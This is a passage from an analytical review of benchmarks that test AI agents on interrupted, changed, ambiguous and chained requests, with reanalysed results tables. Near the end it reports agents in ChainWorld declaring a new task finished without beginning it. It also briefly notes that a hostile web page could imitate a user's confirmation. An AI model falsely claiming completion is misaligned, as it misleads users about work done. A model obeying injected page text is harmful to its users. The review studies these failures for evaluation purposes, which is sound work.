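|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.09 | 10.10 | +138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.24 | 14.06 | +671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.78 | 14.73 | +1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.27 | 14.42 | +186 |
| Qwen3 | 13.12 | 13.50 | +38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 11.45 | 10.95 | +89 |

The researchers conclude that additions increase token use more than the number of actions, and that successful agents often reuse their earlier progress. Haiku wrote an average of 2,624 more tokens on the 99 tasks that it failed with or without the message, which accounts for over 90% of its total increase.

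The paper's text also gives Haiku as an example of a weaker model that recovers with much more work, taking 6.67 more actions and writing 1,808 more tokens. But the results table lists those figures for the three tasks Haiku solved only without the message. On the 52 tasks it solved only with the message, Haiku took 2.31 fewer actions and wrote 331 more tokens. Opus took 2.21 fewer actions and wrote 93 fewer tokens on its 70 such tasks, so the two models differ much less than the text suggests.

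The evidence for reuse is weak because the interrupted counts appear to leave out the replayed actions. Opus averaged 20.22 actions in its baseline runs on retractions, so the replayed part alone should average about 12, yet the average for the whole interrupted run is 12.09. If that figure included the replay, Opus would have stopped almost as soon as the message arrived, but the success curves keep rising for about ten actions afterwards.

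If the counts cover only actions after the user's message, then on additions Opus took about seven actions before the message and about ten after it, compared with 11 for a whole baseline run. An agent that discarded its work and started over would produce similar figures. The paper's reported savings on retractions, 8.13 actions for Opus, would also disappear, because 12 replayed actions and 12 new ones total more than the baseline's 20.

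The success curves also don't show whether agents adapt their existing work or start again. On additions, Opus's success rate reached about 50% within ten actions of the message and 55% within 30. Zou and colleagues take this early rise to mean that most adaptation happens quickly. But ten actions are nearly enough to complete one of these tasks from the beginning, so an agent could start again and still finish in time.

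### The comparison InterruptBench lacks

The baseline agent never receives information it needs for the final goal, so its low score mainly confirms that agents can't guess what users haven't told them. Opus's gain from 22 tasks to 91 comes partly from its ability to adapt, but much of it comes from receiving the missing facts in the message.

To measure the harm done by an interruption, a tester needs a third run in which the agent has the full request from the start. If B is the success rate without the message, M the rate with a message during the run, and F the rate with the full request at the start, then:

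> value of the information = M − B
>
> cost of receiving it late = F − M

For Opus on additions, B is 13% and M is 55%, but InterruptBench's results don't determine F. If F were 58%, the interruption would have lowered Opus's score by three points, and most of the remaining failures would come from tasks that Opus can't do even without an interruption. If F were 80%, the interruption would have lowered the score by 25 points.

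Zou and colleagues don't report this run. They correctly describe the baseline as a lower bound but give no upper bound. They could easily have obtained one by running the same agents on the 165 unaltered WebArena-Lite tasks, since by their first rule the full request is the original task. Without an upper bound, their conclusion that handling interruptions "remains a persistent bottleneck" may be true but doesn't follow from the scores.

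The tests with several messages have the same problem. Here the first request is incomplete, partly wrong and too restrictive all at once, and three messages repair it one piece at a time. The table gives success rates after each number of messages, with the single-addition result for comparison:

| Model | None | One | Two | Three | Single addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.45% | 21.21% | 36.36% | 41.82% | 55.2% |
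| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.24% | 15.15% | 33.33% | 41.21% | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.45% | 19.39% | 33.33% | 38.79% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.85% | 12.12% | 21.21% | 20.61% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 | 4.24% | 11.52% | 18.79% | 23.64% | 26.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.03% | 11.52% | 12.73% | 13.94% | 21.8% |

Success rises with the number of messages because an agent that has received only one still lacks two things it needs, so the rise doesn't show that agents handle repeated interruptions well. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 21.21% to 20.61%, which Zou and colleagues treat as an instructive example of a later message interfering with earlier ones. But the fall is a difference of one task, from 35 to 34, and one task can easily change outcome by chance.

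The last two columns are a fairer comparison because the agent has the complete request by the end in both. Opus scored 13 points lower when the corrections came in three pieces, DeepSeek nine and Mistral eight. Sonnet and Qwen3 lost about three points, and Haiku's score didn't drop. This is some evidence that piecemeal instructions hurt certain models, but the first request in the three-message test was also further from the goal, so those agents may have had more to undo.

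### The timing of the message

Zou and colleagues repeated the test, sending the message at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the baseline run. They conclude that large models do best when the message comes late, because they can repair work already done, while smaller models do best when it comes early.

The data for this are unreliable. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical scores on all five sites at the 40%, 60% and 80% points, and so do Qwen3 and Mistral at the 80% point. Different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so someone probably copied rows by mistake. Haiku's overall score at the 60% point is 27.88% in this table, but it solved 38.2% of the additions in the main test, which also used the 60% point.

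Opus and Sonnet have no duplicated rows. Opus's score rose from 47.27% with the message at 20% to 56.97% with it at 80%, while Sonnet's fell from 47.27% to 42.42%. Opus's result is surprising because a message at 20% is the closest InterruptBench comes to giving the full request at the start. Repeated runs might show whether the effect is real.

### Interrupted reasoning

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) compares models' accuracy after an interruption with their accuracy when they reason uninterrupted, a comparison that InterruptBench lacks. The models solve mathematics and programming problems by writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer; they don't operate a computer. The researchers altered each problem, stopped the model at a chosen fraction of its reasoning, inserted a correction that restored the original problem, and let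 the model continue.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. When the models were given the altered problems without any correction, almost none of their answers matched those of the original problems. The models therefore needed the corrections to reach the original answers, which makes this a cleaner test than the retractions in InterruptBench.

Many errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt. In one programming problem, a correction raised the lowest score a jury could give from 0 to 1. The model detected that this contradicted the original statement and alternated between accepting the correction and keeping the original. When corrections arrived 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors.

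The researchers added a sentence, written as if by the model itself, confirming that the correction came from the user and that the model needed to take it into account. This removed the loss on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones and on programming. An agent that reads web pages couldn't safely trust such a sentence wherever it appeared, because a hostile page could contain the same words. The software would have to mark the user's real messages in a way that a page can't imitate.

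The Randyland run failed after the agent had accepted the user's message, so trusting the user more wouldn't have prevented the failure. Interrupting a model's reasoning leaves outdated text in its notes, and interrupting a computer task can also leave outdated entries in a form.

### Changed requests in EgoUseBench

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides the full-request comparison for agents that operate websites. In its tests, the agent sees recorded video from the point of view of an imagined user wearing smart glasses, and works on local imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. A user who is cooking might ask it to add the tortillas in view to a shopping cart, and later ask for a spread as well.

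In 142 of the 200 main tasks, the user changes the request. The follow-up narrows the request in 73 tasks, adds something in 47, replaces one choice with another in 14 and drops a requirement in eight. Each model attempted every task in three settings. In the first, it received the final request as text. In the second, it received the whole video and all the user's messages before starting. In the third, the video and messages arrived during the run, which could last up to 20 steps. The website and the goal were the same each time:

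| Model | Final request as text | Video and all messages before the start | Video and messages during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 92.3% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 90.8% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.6% | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 86.6% | 68.3% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.4% | 43.0% | 38.7% |

On average, agents scored less than two points lower when they received the messages during the run than when they had them all beforehand. For each model, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The drop from the first setting to the second is far larger, especially for the weaker models. In the second setting, the agent itself has to identify objects in the video and combine the user's successive messages. Testing only the first and third settings would have made much of that difficulty look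 like an effect of the interruption.

Many individual task results changed even though the totals changed little. Qwen3.5-27B failed 22 tasks in the third setting that it had solved in the second, but also solved 16 that it had failed. Chen, Yi and colleagues report an adaptation rate, the share of tasks solved beforehand that the agent also solves when the messages come during the run. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B is 63.9%. Like D-GARA's robust success rate, this measure leaves out newly solved tasks.

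The interruptions were also mild, because most came before the agent had done anything that needed undoing. In nearly four out of five runs that received an update, the agent had selected nothing on the website when it arrived. (This count includes 30 tasks in which the video changed and the request didn't.) Only 14.6% of updates arrived when the website satisfied the old request but not the new one. In those runs the six models succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 65% when nothing was selected. The higher rate isn't evidence that undoing work is easy, because an agent that has already met the first request when the update arrives is probably doing one of the easier tasks.

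A separate experiment with 98 of the tasks tested later changes more directly. In one condition the follow-up arrived during the work, after two or three steps on average. In the other, the software waited until the agent had declared itself finished, then sent the follow-up and let it resume on the same website:

| Model | Follow-up during the work | Follow-up after the agent finished |
|---|---|---|
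| GPT-6.1 Terra | 89.8% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.5% | 53.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44.9% | 29.6% |

All three models did clearly worse with the late follow-up. DeepSeek failed 26 tasks that it had solved with the earlier follow-up. In 20 of the 26, it found everything the new request called for but left something extra in place, and in 19 of those 20, the extra item was a choice it had made before the follow-up. In one case, it had saved a lesson on ironing T-shirts when the user asked for a tutorial on operating the iron instead. It saved a suitable tutorial but didn't remove the first lesson.

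The late follow-up also left fewer steps, since it reached DeepSeek after about eight of its 20 steps on average. But in the ironing task the agent stopped at step 10, with plenty of steps left to delete one entry. An agent could avoid many of these errors by checking everything it has selected against the latest request before it stops.

Chen, Yi and colleagues also tested whether more changes make a task harder. They wrote two versions of each of 46 tasks, with the same final goal and the same scheduled time for the last change but more messages in one version, and ran each version three times. Adding an intermediate request never lowered the average score, while splitting one message into two sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. An extra message gives the agent another chance to apply a change to the wrong item, but it can also prompt the agent to correct an earlier mistake. This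 comparison is better evidence than InterruptBench's rising scores because both versions contain the same information by the end.

In both benchmarks, the agent still has a record of its earlier work when the message arrives. A crash or a strict interruption may erase some of that record. *ContinuityBench* stops agents partway through tool and terminal tasks and has them resume from the current state of the machine. The agents get no account of the earlier work, a summary, or a summary and the full list of actions. Although the request never changes, average success with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. The summary alone worked better than the summary with the list in 11 of 18 comparisons, apparently because the longer record sometimes influenced agents too strongly.

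## Clarifying questions and follow-up tasks

An agent receives user interruptions without asking, but it has to ask for any detail missing from the task, such as which of two teams to invite to the budget meeting. Testers usually have a simulated user answer such questions. Follow-up tasks are simpler to test because the tester can write them all in advance, but the agent has to start each one with the machine in whatever state the previous task left it.

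### How a simulated user works

*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 201 phone tasks, 45 of which require the agent to ask the user for missing information. An annotator writes a complete request, such as sending "Hello" to Kevin at a particular email address, then deletes the address and checks that it isn't stored on the phone, for instance in the contacts. A second language model, GPT-4.1, plays the phone's owner and receives the full request and the missing address.

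Besides tapping and typing, the agent can ask the user a question. GPT-4.1 answers it, and the agent receives the answer with the next screenshot. GPT-4.1 is instructed to answer only from the information it has been given and to politely refuse questions that have nothing to do with the task. A fixed script would be hard to write because one agent may ask for Kevin's address and another may ask which Kevin the user means.

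The method comes from τ-bench (Yao et al., 2024), in which a simulated customer holds a whole conversation with an agent that has software tools and must follow a company's rules. In MobileWorld, the simulated user speaks only when the agent asks something.

An agent can fail such a task by guessing an address instead of asking for it, or by getting the address and then not using it. It can also ask when the request was already complete, which wastes the user's time but doesn't harm the result. A check on the phone's final state can't distinguish the first two errors and doesn't detect the third.

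### Agents that don't ask

In one MobileWorld task, the user asked for the driving distance to Tianjin "from my hometown". The agent entered Tianjin correctly in the map but made up Shanghai as the hometown, so it got the distance wrong.

The table compares the 116 tasks that need only the phone with the 45 that need a question. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini each used a separate model to find their targets on the screen:

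| Agent | Phone-only tasks solved | Ask-the-user tasks solved | Questions per ask-the-user task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 62.2% | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 37.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 24.4% | 0.36 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 26.3% | 32.4% | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.9% | 6.7% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.8% | 4.4% | 0.00 |

Gemini was the best of these models at ordinary phone tasks, but GPT-5 solved more than twice as many of the tasks that required asking the user questions. The models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but they show how much models of similar skill can differ in their tendency to ask.

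Kong and colleagues also give each agent a score for the quality of its questions. A task earns q = s/c, where s is 1 if the agent solved it and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of questions it asked. A task in which it asked nothing earns 0, even if it guessed right. Then:

> question quality = Σ q / (45 + number of other tasks in which the agent asked something)

This score is enough to show that most of Gemini's failures came in tasks where it asked no questions. It asked 16 questions in all, so it asked nothing in at least 29 of the 45 tasks. Its quality score of 0.19 means that the q values add up to at least 8.3, and since no task can score more than 1, it must have solved at least nine tasks after asking. It solved 11 in total, so it solved at most two without asking. At least 27 of its 34 failures were therefore tasks in which it never asked. When it did ask, it solved the task at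 least 56% of the time, about the same as its rate on phone-only tasks, so its difficulty was in recognizing that information was missing.

The quality score is less useful for telling needless questions from repeated ones. GPT-5 solved 28 of the 45 tasks and scored 0.40. It could have earned that score by asking exactly one question in each task it solved and a needless question in about 25 of the other 156 tasks, or by never asking needlessly but often taking two questions to finish. Kong and colleagues read low quality scores as a sign of unnecessary questions, but a task that needs two separate answers also loses half its credit.

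The two larger Qwen models passed three and two of the 45 tasks without asking a question. Either the missing detail could be found or guessed, or the checker was too lenient. These five passes hardly affect the comparison between GPT-5 and Gemini, but they are the two Qwen models' only successes on these tasks.

### The same request at four levels of clarity

The published MobileWorld scores don't include the complete requests that the annotators started from. It is therefore unclear how many of the 45 tasks an agent would have solved if nothing had been missing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, wrote the same phone tasks at different levels of clarity, which makes that comparison possible. They started from a list of what the user wants and removed information from the instruction step by step:

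| Level | What the instruction contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Every requirement and the steps to follow | Open the McDonald's app, search for the Filet-O-Fish meal, pick a medium Coke Zero, then no ice, and so on |
| Standard | Every requirement, but no steps | Order a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
| Incomplete | The main item, with details missing | Order a Filet-O-Fish meal |
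| Ambiguous | Not even the main item | Order a hamburger meal |

The benchmark has 240 tasks in 25 apps, and 108 of the tasks require the agent to ask a clarifying question. The published percentages are consistent with 66 underlying requests, each written in detailed, standard and ambiguous versions. The 42 requests that had details to leave out would also have an incomplete version.

An agent that orders the meal without asking will usually get whatever the app selects by default. Sun, Li and colleagues therefore make sure that the user never wants the default. If the app selects Coke, for example, the user wants Coke Zero. This prevents agents from passing by luck, as the Qwen models may have done in MobileWorld. It also makes not asking look worse than it would be in ordinary use, since many people want the default and would rather not be asked.

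GPT-5 plays the user. It answers questions about details on the list and says it has no preference about anything else. If the instruction was already complete, or the agent asks whether to press a button, GPT-5 tells the agent to decide for itself.

Two measures evaluate the conversation. Information gain is the share of missing details that the agent obtained by asking. If the only missing details are the drink and the ice, an agent that asks only about the drink gets 50%. The second measure is the share of the agent's questions that are acceptable. A question is unacceptable if it asks for something the agent already knows, concerns a detail the user doesn't care about, asks the user to choose without giving the options, or seeks permission for a trivial step.

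Four agents in the test were able to ask. Fairy is a framework that combines a planning model with a second model to carry out the plan:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Information gain | Acceptable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy (GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash) | 40.4% | 17.7% | 73.7% |
| Fairy (GPT-4o and UI-TARS-7B) | 29.2% | 6.7% | 68.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 21.7% | 12.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.0% | 2.4% | 88.9% |

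Sun, Li and colleagues call these agents "polite but lazy" because most of their questions were acceptable but they left most of the gaps unfilled. That seems right for UI-TARS and Qwen. But the share of acceptable questions is of little use without the information gain, because an agent can score 100% by asking one good question and guessing everything else.

AutoGLM, a phone model that can't ask the user questions when run in its own software, solved 65.2% of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. The paper says it showed "zero willingness" to interact, which is an unfair description because it had no way to do so. At the lower levels of clarity, it still met some of the user's requirements, as an agent would if it ordered the right meal with the wrong drink.

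The clearest evidence that asking questions mattered comes from a small follow-up. The stronger version of Fairy solved 26.2% of the incomplete tasks, which would be 11 of the 42. Sun, Li and colleagues reran the solved tasks with questions switched off, and Fairy failed every one. Some would have failed on a second try anyway, but even if Fairy had only a 50% chance of repeating each success, it would fail all 11 only about once in 2,000 times. The share of requirements it met fell from 100% to 23.8%, so in the successful runs it had been using the answers to its questions.

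Neither benchmark reports how often an agent gets an answer and then ignores it. AmbiBench's records could be used to count this, since they show which details the agent obtained and which it got right in the end. Without that count, a low success rate after good questions could mean either that the agent ignored the answers or that it is bad at operating the app. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS probably had the second problem in MobileWorld, where it asked the most questions and solved about a third of the tasks.

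### A visa form and a shortage of money

In both phone benchmarks, the instruction leaves out information the agent needs. In six of the 108 long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent may instead have to discover the problem in the documents, sometimes at a point that would take a person hours to reach.

One of the six is an application for a form that foreign students need for an American visa. The user says that all the documents are on the desktop and asks the agent to check everything before submitting. The programme costs $18,000, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000, and the website warns that it rejects applications that show insufficient funds. In one run that the paper describes, the agent completed all nine questionnaires, noticed the shortfall, and stopped before the final signature. At step 283 it explained the problem to the simulated user and asked for a new certificate.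 Weaker agents submitted the application as it was.

The agent then asked the user about the new certificate before going on, because the file was in a hidden folder with a random name and had the same account number, period and deposit date as the old one. A careful assistant should probably do the same, but the odd folder looks like a side effect of how the test software delivers files. If so, the agent's question was about a problem with the simulation rather than with the application.

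Claude Opus 4.7 averaged a partial score of 52.0% on the six tasks, and GPT-5.5 averaged 43.1%. XLANG Lab's team takes this as a sign that Opus is better at judging when to involve the user. The scores are weak evidence for that, because they cover everything in each task, including the questionnaires, and each model fully completed only one of the six. The nine-point gap could also come from a single task on which Opus scored about 53 points higher. The visa score is misleading too, because Opus asked for the certificate, checked the new one and submitted the application, but lost marks through a fault in the scoring.

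The team tested its simulated user, which neither phone benchmark reports doing. It took 20 intermediate states per task, had four models answer as the user would, and asked people whether each answer was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which plays the user in the benchmark, scored 100%, as did both versions of GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.83%. The paper says the test covered 20 tasks, which would mean 400 answers per model, but 95.83% is not a possible score out of 400. It equals 115 out of 120, which fits 20 answers for each of the six tasks. With 120 answers, a perfect score means the true rate of reasonable answers is probably above 97%.

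That is good evidence that the simulated user's replies are rarely wrong, but it doesn't show that the simulated user behaves like a person. Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the agents tested, so in its own runs the same model was both user and agent.

### How real users behave

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined about 16,000 sessions between people and AI agents. Half came from an assistant used internally, a quarter from the coding conversations in SWE-chat and a quarter from records of computer use. Users sent more than one message in 75.9% of the sessions, with a median of ten in those sessions. They added requirements as they went, looked at intermediate results and objected when something was wrong.

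In 38.7% of these longer sessions, at least one message was a correction, compared with 2.0% of single-message sessions. The paper calls this a 19-fold difference, which is misleading. The researchers found corrections by searching for typical words, and a person who sends one message has usually had no reply to correct, so much of the 2.0% may be false positives. The longer sessions also averaged 25.8 messages, so there were many more chances of a match. The paper's counts of reasons for correction total about 12,000, or roughly 4% of the approximately 312,000 messages in those sessions, which makes corrections about twice as common per message as in single-message sessions.

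About 7,000 of the 12,000 complaints concerned lost context, compared with 2,100 for a wrong approach, 1,900 for a wrong format, 714 for ignored instructions and 316 for invented facts. The categories also depend on keywords, so the exact split is uncertain. But the most common complaint, that the agent had forgotten something, fits the results of the tests of changed requests, where agents left old choices in place.

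Lv and colleagues argue that language models are poor stand-ins for real users because they write long, helpful messages and rarely object. A model may even drop its role and start doing the task itself. Lv's team gives each simulated user a job, a personality, a level of technical skill and a set of memories that keeps its answers consistent. They instruct it to send short messages, ask for one thing at a time and check the agent's results. Software flags any message over 1,500 characters as a likely sign that the model has dropped its role, since 99.2% of real follow-ups are shorter.

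Simulated users can make an agent's score too high or too low. Those in MobileWorld and AmbiBench reply at once and never misremember details such as an address, so asking them questions helps an agent more than asking a busy person would. But they also don't interrupt when the agent guesses wrong, for example by entering the wrong city in a map. A real user watching the screen would probably object, so an agent that never asks may do better in practice than in the test.

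A simulated user that gives away too much also favours agents that ask broad questions. In MobileWorld, GPT-4.1 plays the user and has the complete original request in its prompt. The software gives the agent "what is the exact requirements?" as an example question. An agent that copies it might get every missing detail in one reply without having worked out what was missing. AmbiBench would count the same question as unacceptable because it offers no options.

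Wrong answers from the simulated user penalise agents that ask questions. If the user answers correctly with probability a and a task needs n answers, even a perfect agent that asks for them can expect a success rate of at most aⁿ. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the user, a is 95.83%, so the limit for a task needing three answers is 88%. An agent that guesses doesn't face this limit, though it will usually do far worse for other reasons. Testers can find these cases by reading the conversations from failed runs, then replace any run in which the user gave false information.

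Lv and colleagues trained two models on 6,300 of their simulated conversations, and the models' overall scores on the team's own benchmark rose by 4.1% and 15.7%. That benchmark also uses a simulated user, so the gains may partly reflect practice with the way such users talk.

### Several tasks in one session

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested follow-up turns without a simulated user. It built 347 chains of two to four OSWorld tasks and gave each chain to the agent in two ways. In one, a single message listed all the tasks in order. In the other, the agent got one task at a time on the same desktop, receiving each new task after it stopped work on the previous one.

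When two tasks are joined, the first can make the second impossible by closing a program or overwriting a file that the second needs. The researchers wrote rules that score each ordered pair of tasks for such conflicts and favour pairs in which one task uses a file that the other has produced. Software then searched for chains of compatible tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each chain could plausibly be one person's session, and rejected 9 of 389.

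The agent had 75 steps per task. It could divide them freely when it had the whole list, but not when the tasks came singly. Each model ran once per chain in each condition:

| Model | Chains completed, all tasks at once | Chains completed, one at a time | Tasks solved, all at once | Tasks solved, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
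| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

An agent has to succeed at two to four tasks in a row to complete a chain, so even the best completion rate is low compared with ordinary OSWorld scores. If GPT-5.5 solved each task with a 63% chance, independently of the others, it would complete 40% of the two-task chains, 25% of the three-task chains and 16% of the four-task chains, or about 27% overall if the lengths were equally common. It actually completed 31%, the best result. The low completion rates are therefore about what the task scores predict, and are not evidence that agents lose track of a session.

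Lower scores on individual tasks would show that chaining makes them harder. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, score 79% to 83% on ordinary OSWorld tasks. An agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks throughout would complete about half of the chains. Both models completed far fewer, which suggests that tasks are harder in a chain. However, the set-ups differ, and only 189 of OSWorld's tasks appear in any chain. Siu and colleagues say that the comparison isn't matched. Running those 189 tasks singly, with the same software and step limit, would settle the question.

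GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi did better when they got the tasks one at a time, and all three gains were statistically significant by McNemar's test. Some of the gain may come from the scoring. When an agent gets the whole list, all the checkers run at the end, but when it gets the tasks one at a time, each checker runs as soon as the agent stops work on that task and misses any damage the agent does later. For example, an agent that booked Room 4 and then deleted the booking while handling the next request would still pass the first task. The researchers chose chains whose checkers can all run on the final desktop, so they could rerun them at the end to see how many early successes survived.

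The gain seems to contradict a well-known result about chatbots. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, mostly because the models became less consistent. They tended to answer before they had all the facts and then stick too closely to that answer.

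In ChainWorld, each message is a complete task, and nothing in the second message makes the agent's answer to the first one wrong. Laban and colleagues' models got one task in fragments, so an early answer was likely to need revision. For example, someone who asks for Room 4 on Thursday, and later for the same room next month, is giving two complete tasks, while someone who asks for a room, then says Thursday, then says Room 4, is giving one task in fragments. InterruptBench's three-message test also splits one task across messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 13 points on it. Users can therefore reasonably hand over separate jobs one by one, but they should give all the details of any one job together.

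Siu and colleagues also had a language model label the main cause of failure in 320 failed runs, 40 for each model in each condition:

| Main cause of failure | All tasks at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Right kind of output, wrong value or format | 72% | 47% |
| Several tasks started, none finished | 7% | 22% |
| Stopped after at most one action on a later task | 1% | 15% |
| Stuck on the first task | 8% | 12% |
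| Wrote scripts or tests instead of the output | 6% | 1% |
| Files or software failed | 4% | 2% |

When the agent was given the whole list, most failures were near misses, such as a spreadsheet with one wrong figure. When it was given separate tasks, the failures were more varied. In about 24 of the 160 failed runs with separate tasks, the agent received a new task and declared it finished almost immediately. The history it works from already ends with a completed task, and it may have treated the new request as part of that task. This failure is serious for the user, who is told that work is finished when the agent never began it, but it is easy to catch. The software around the model could reject a claim of completion until the agent has at least looked at the result of the new request.
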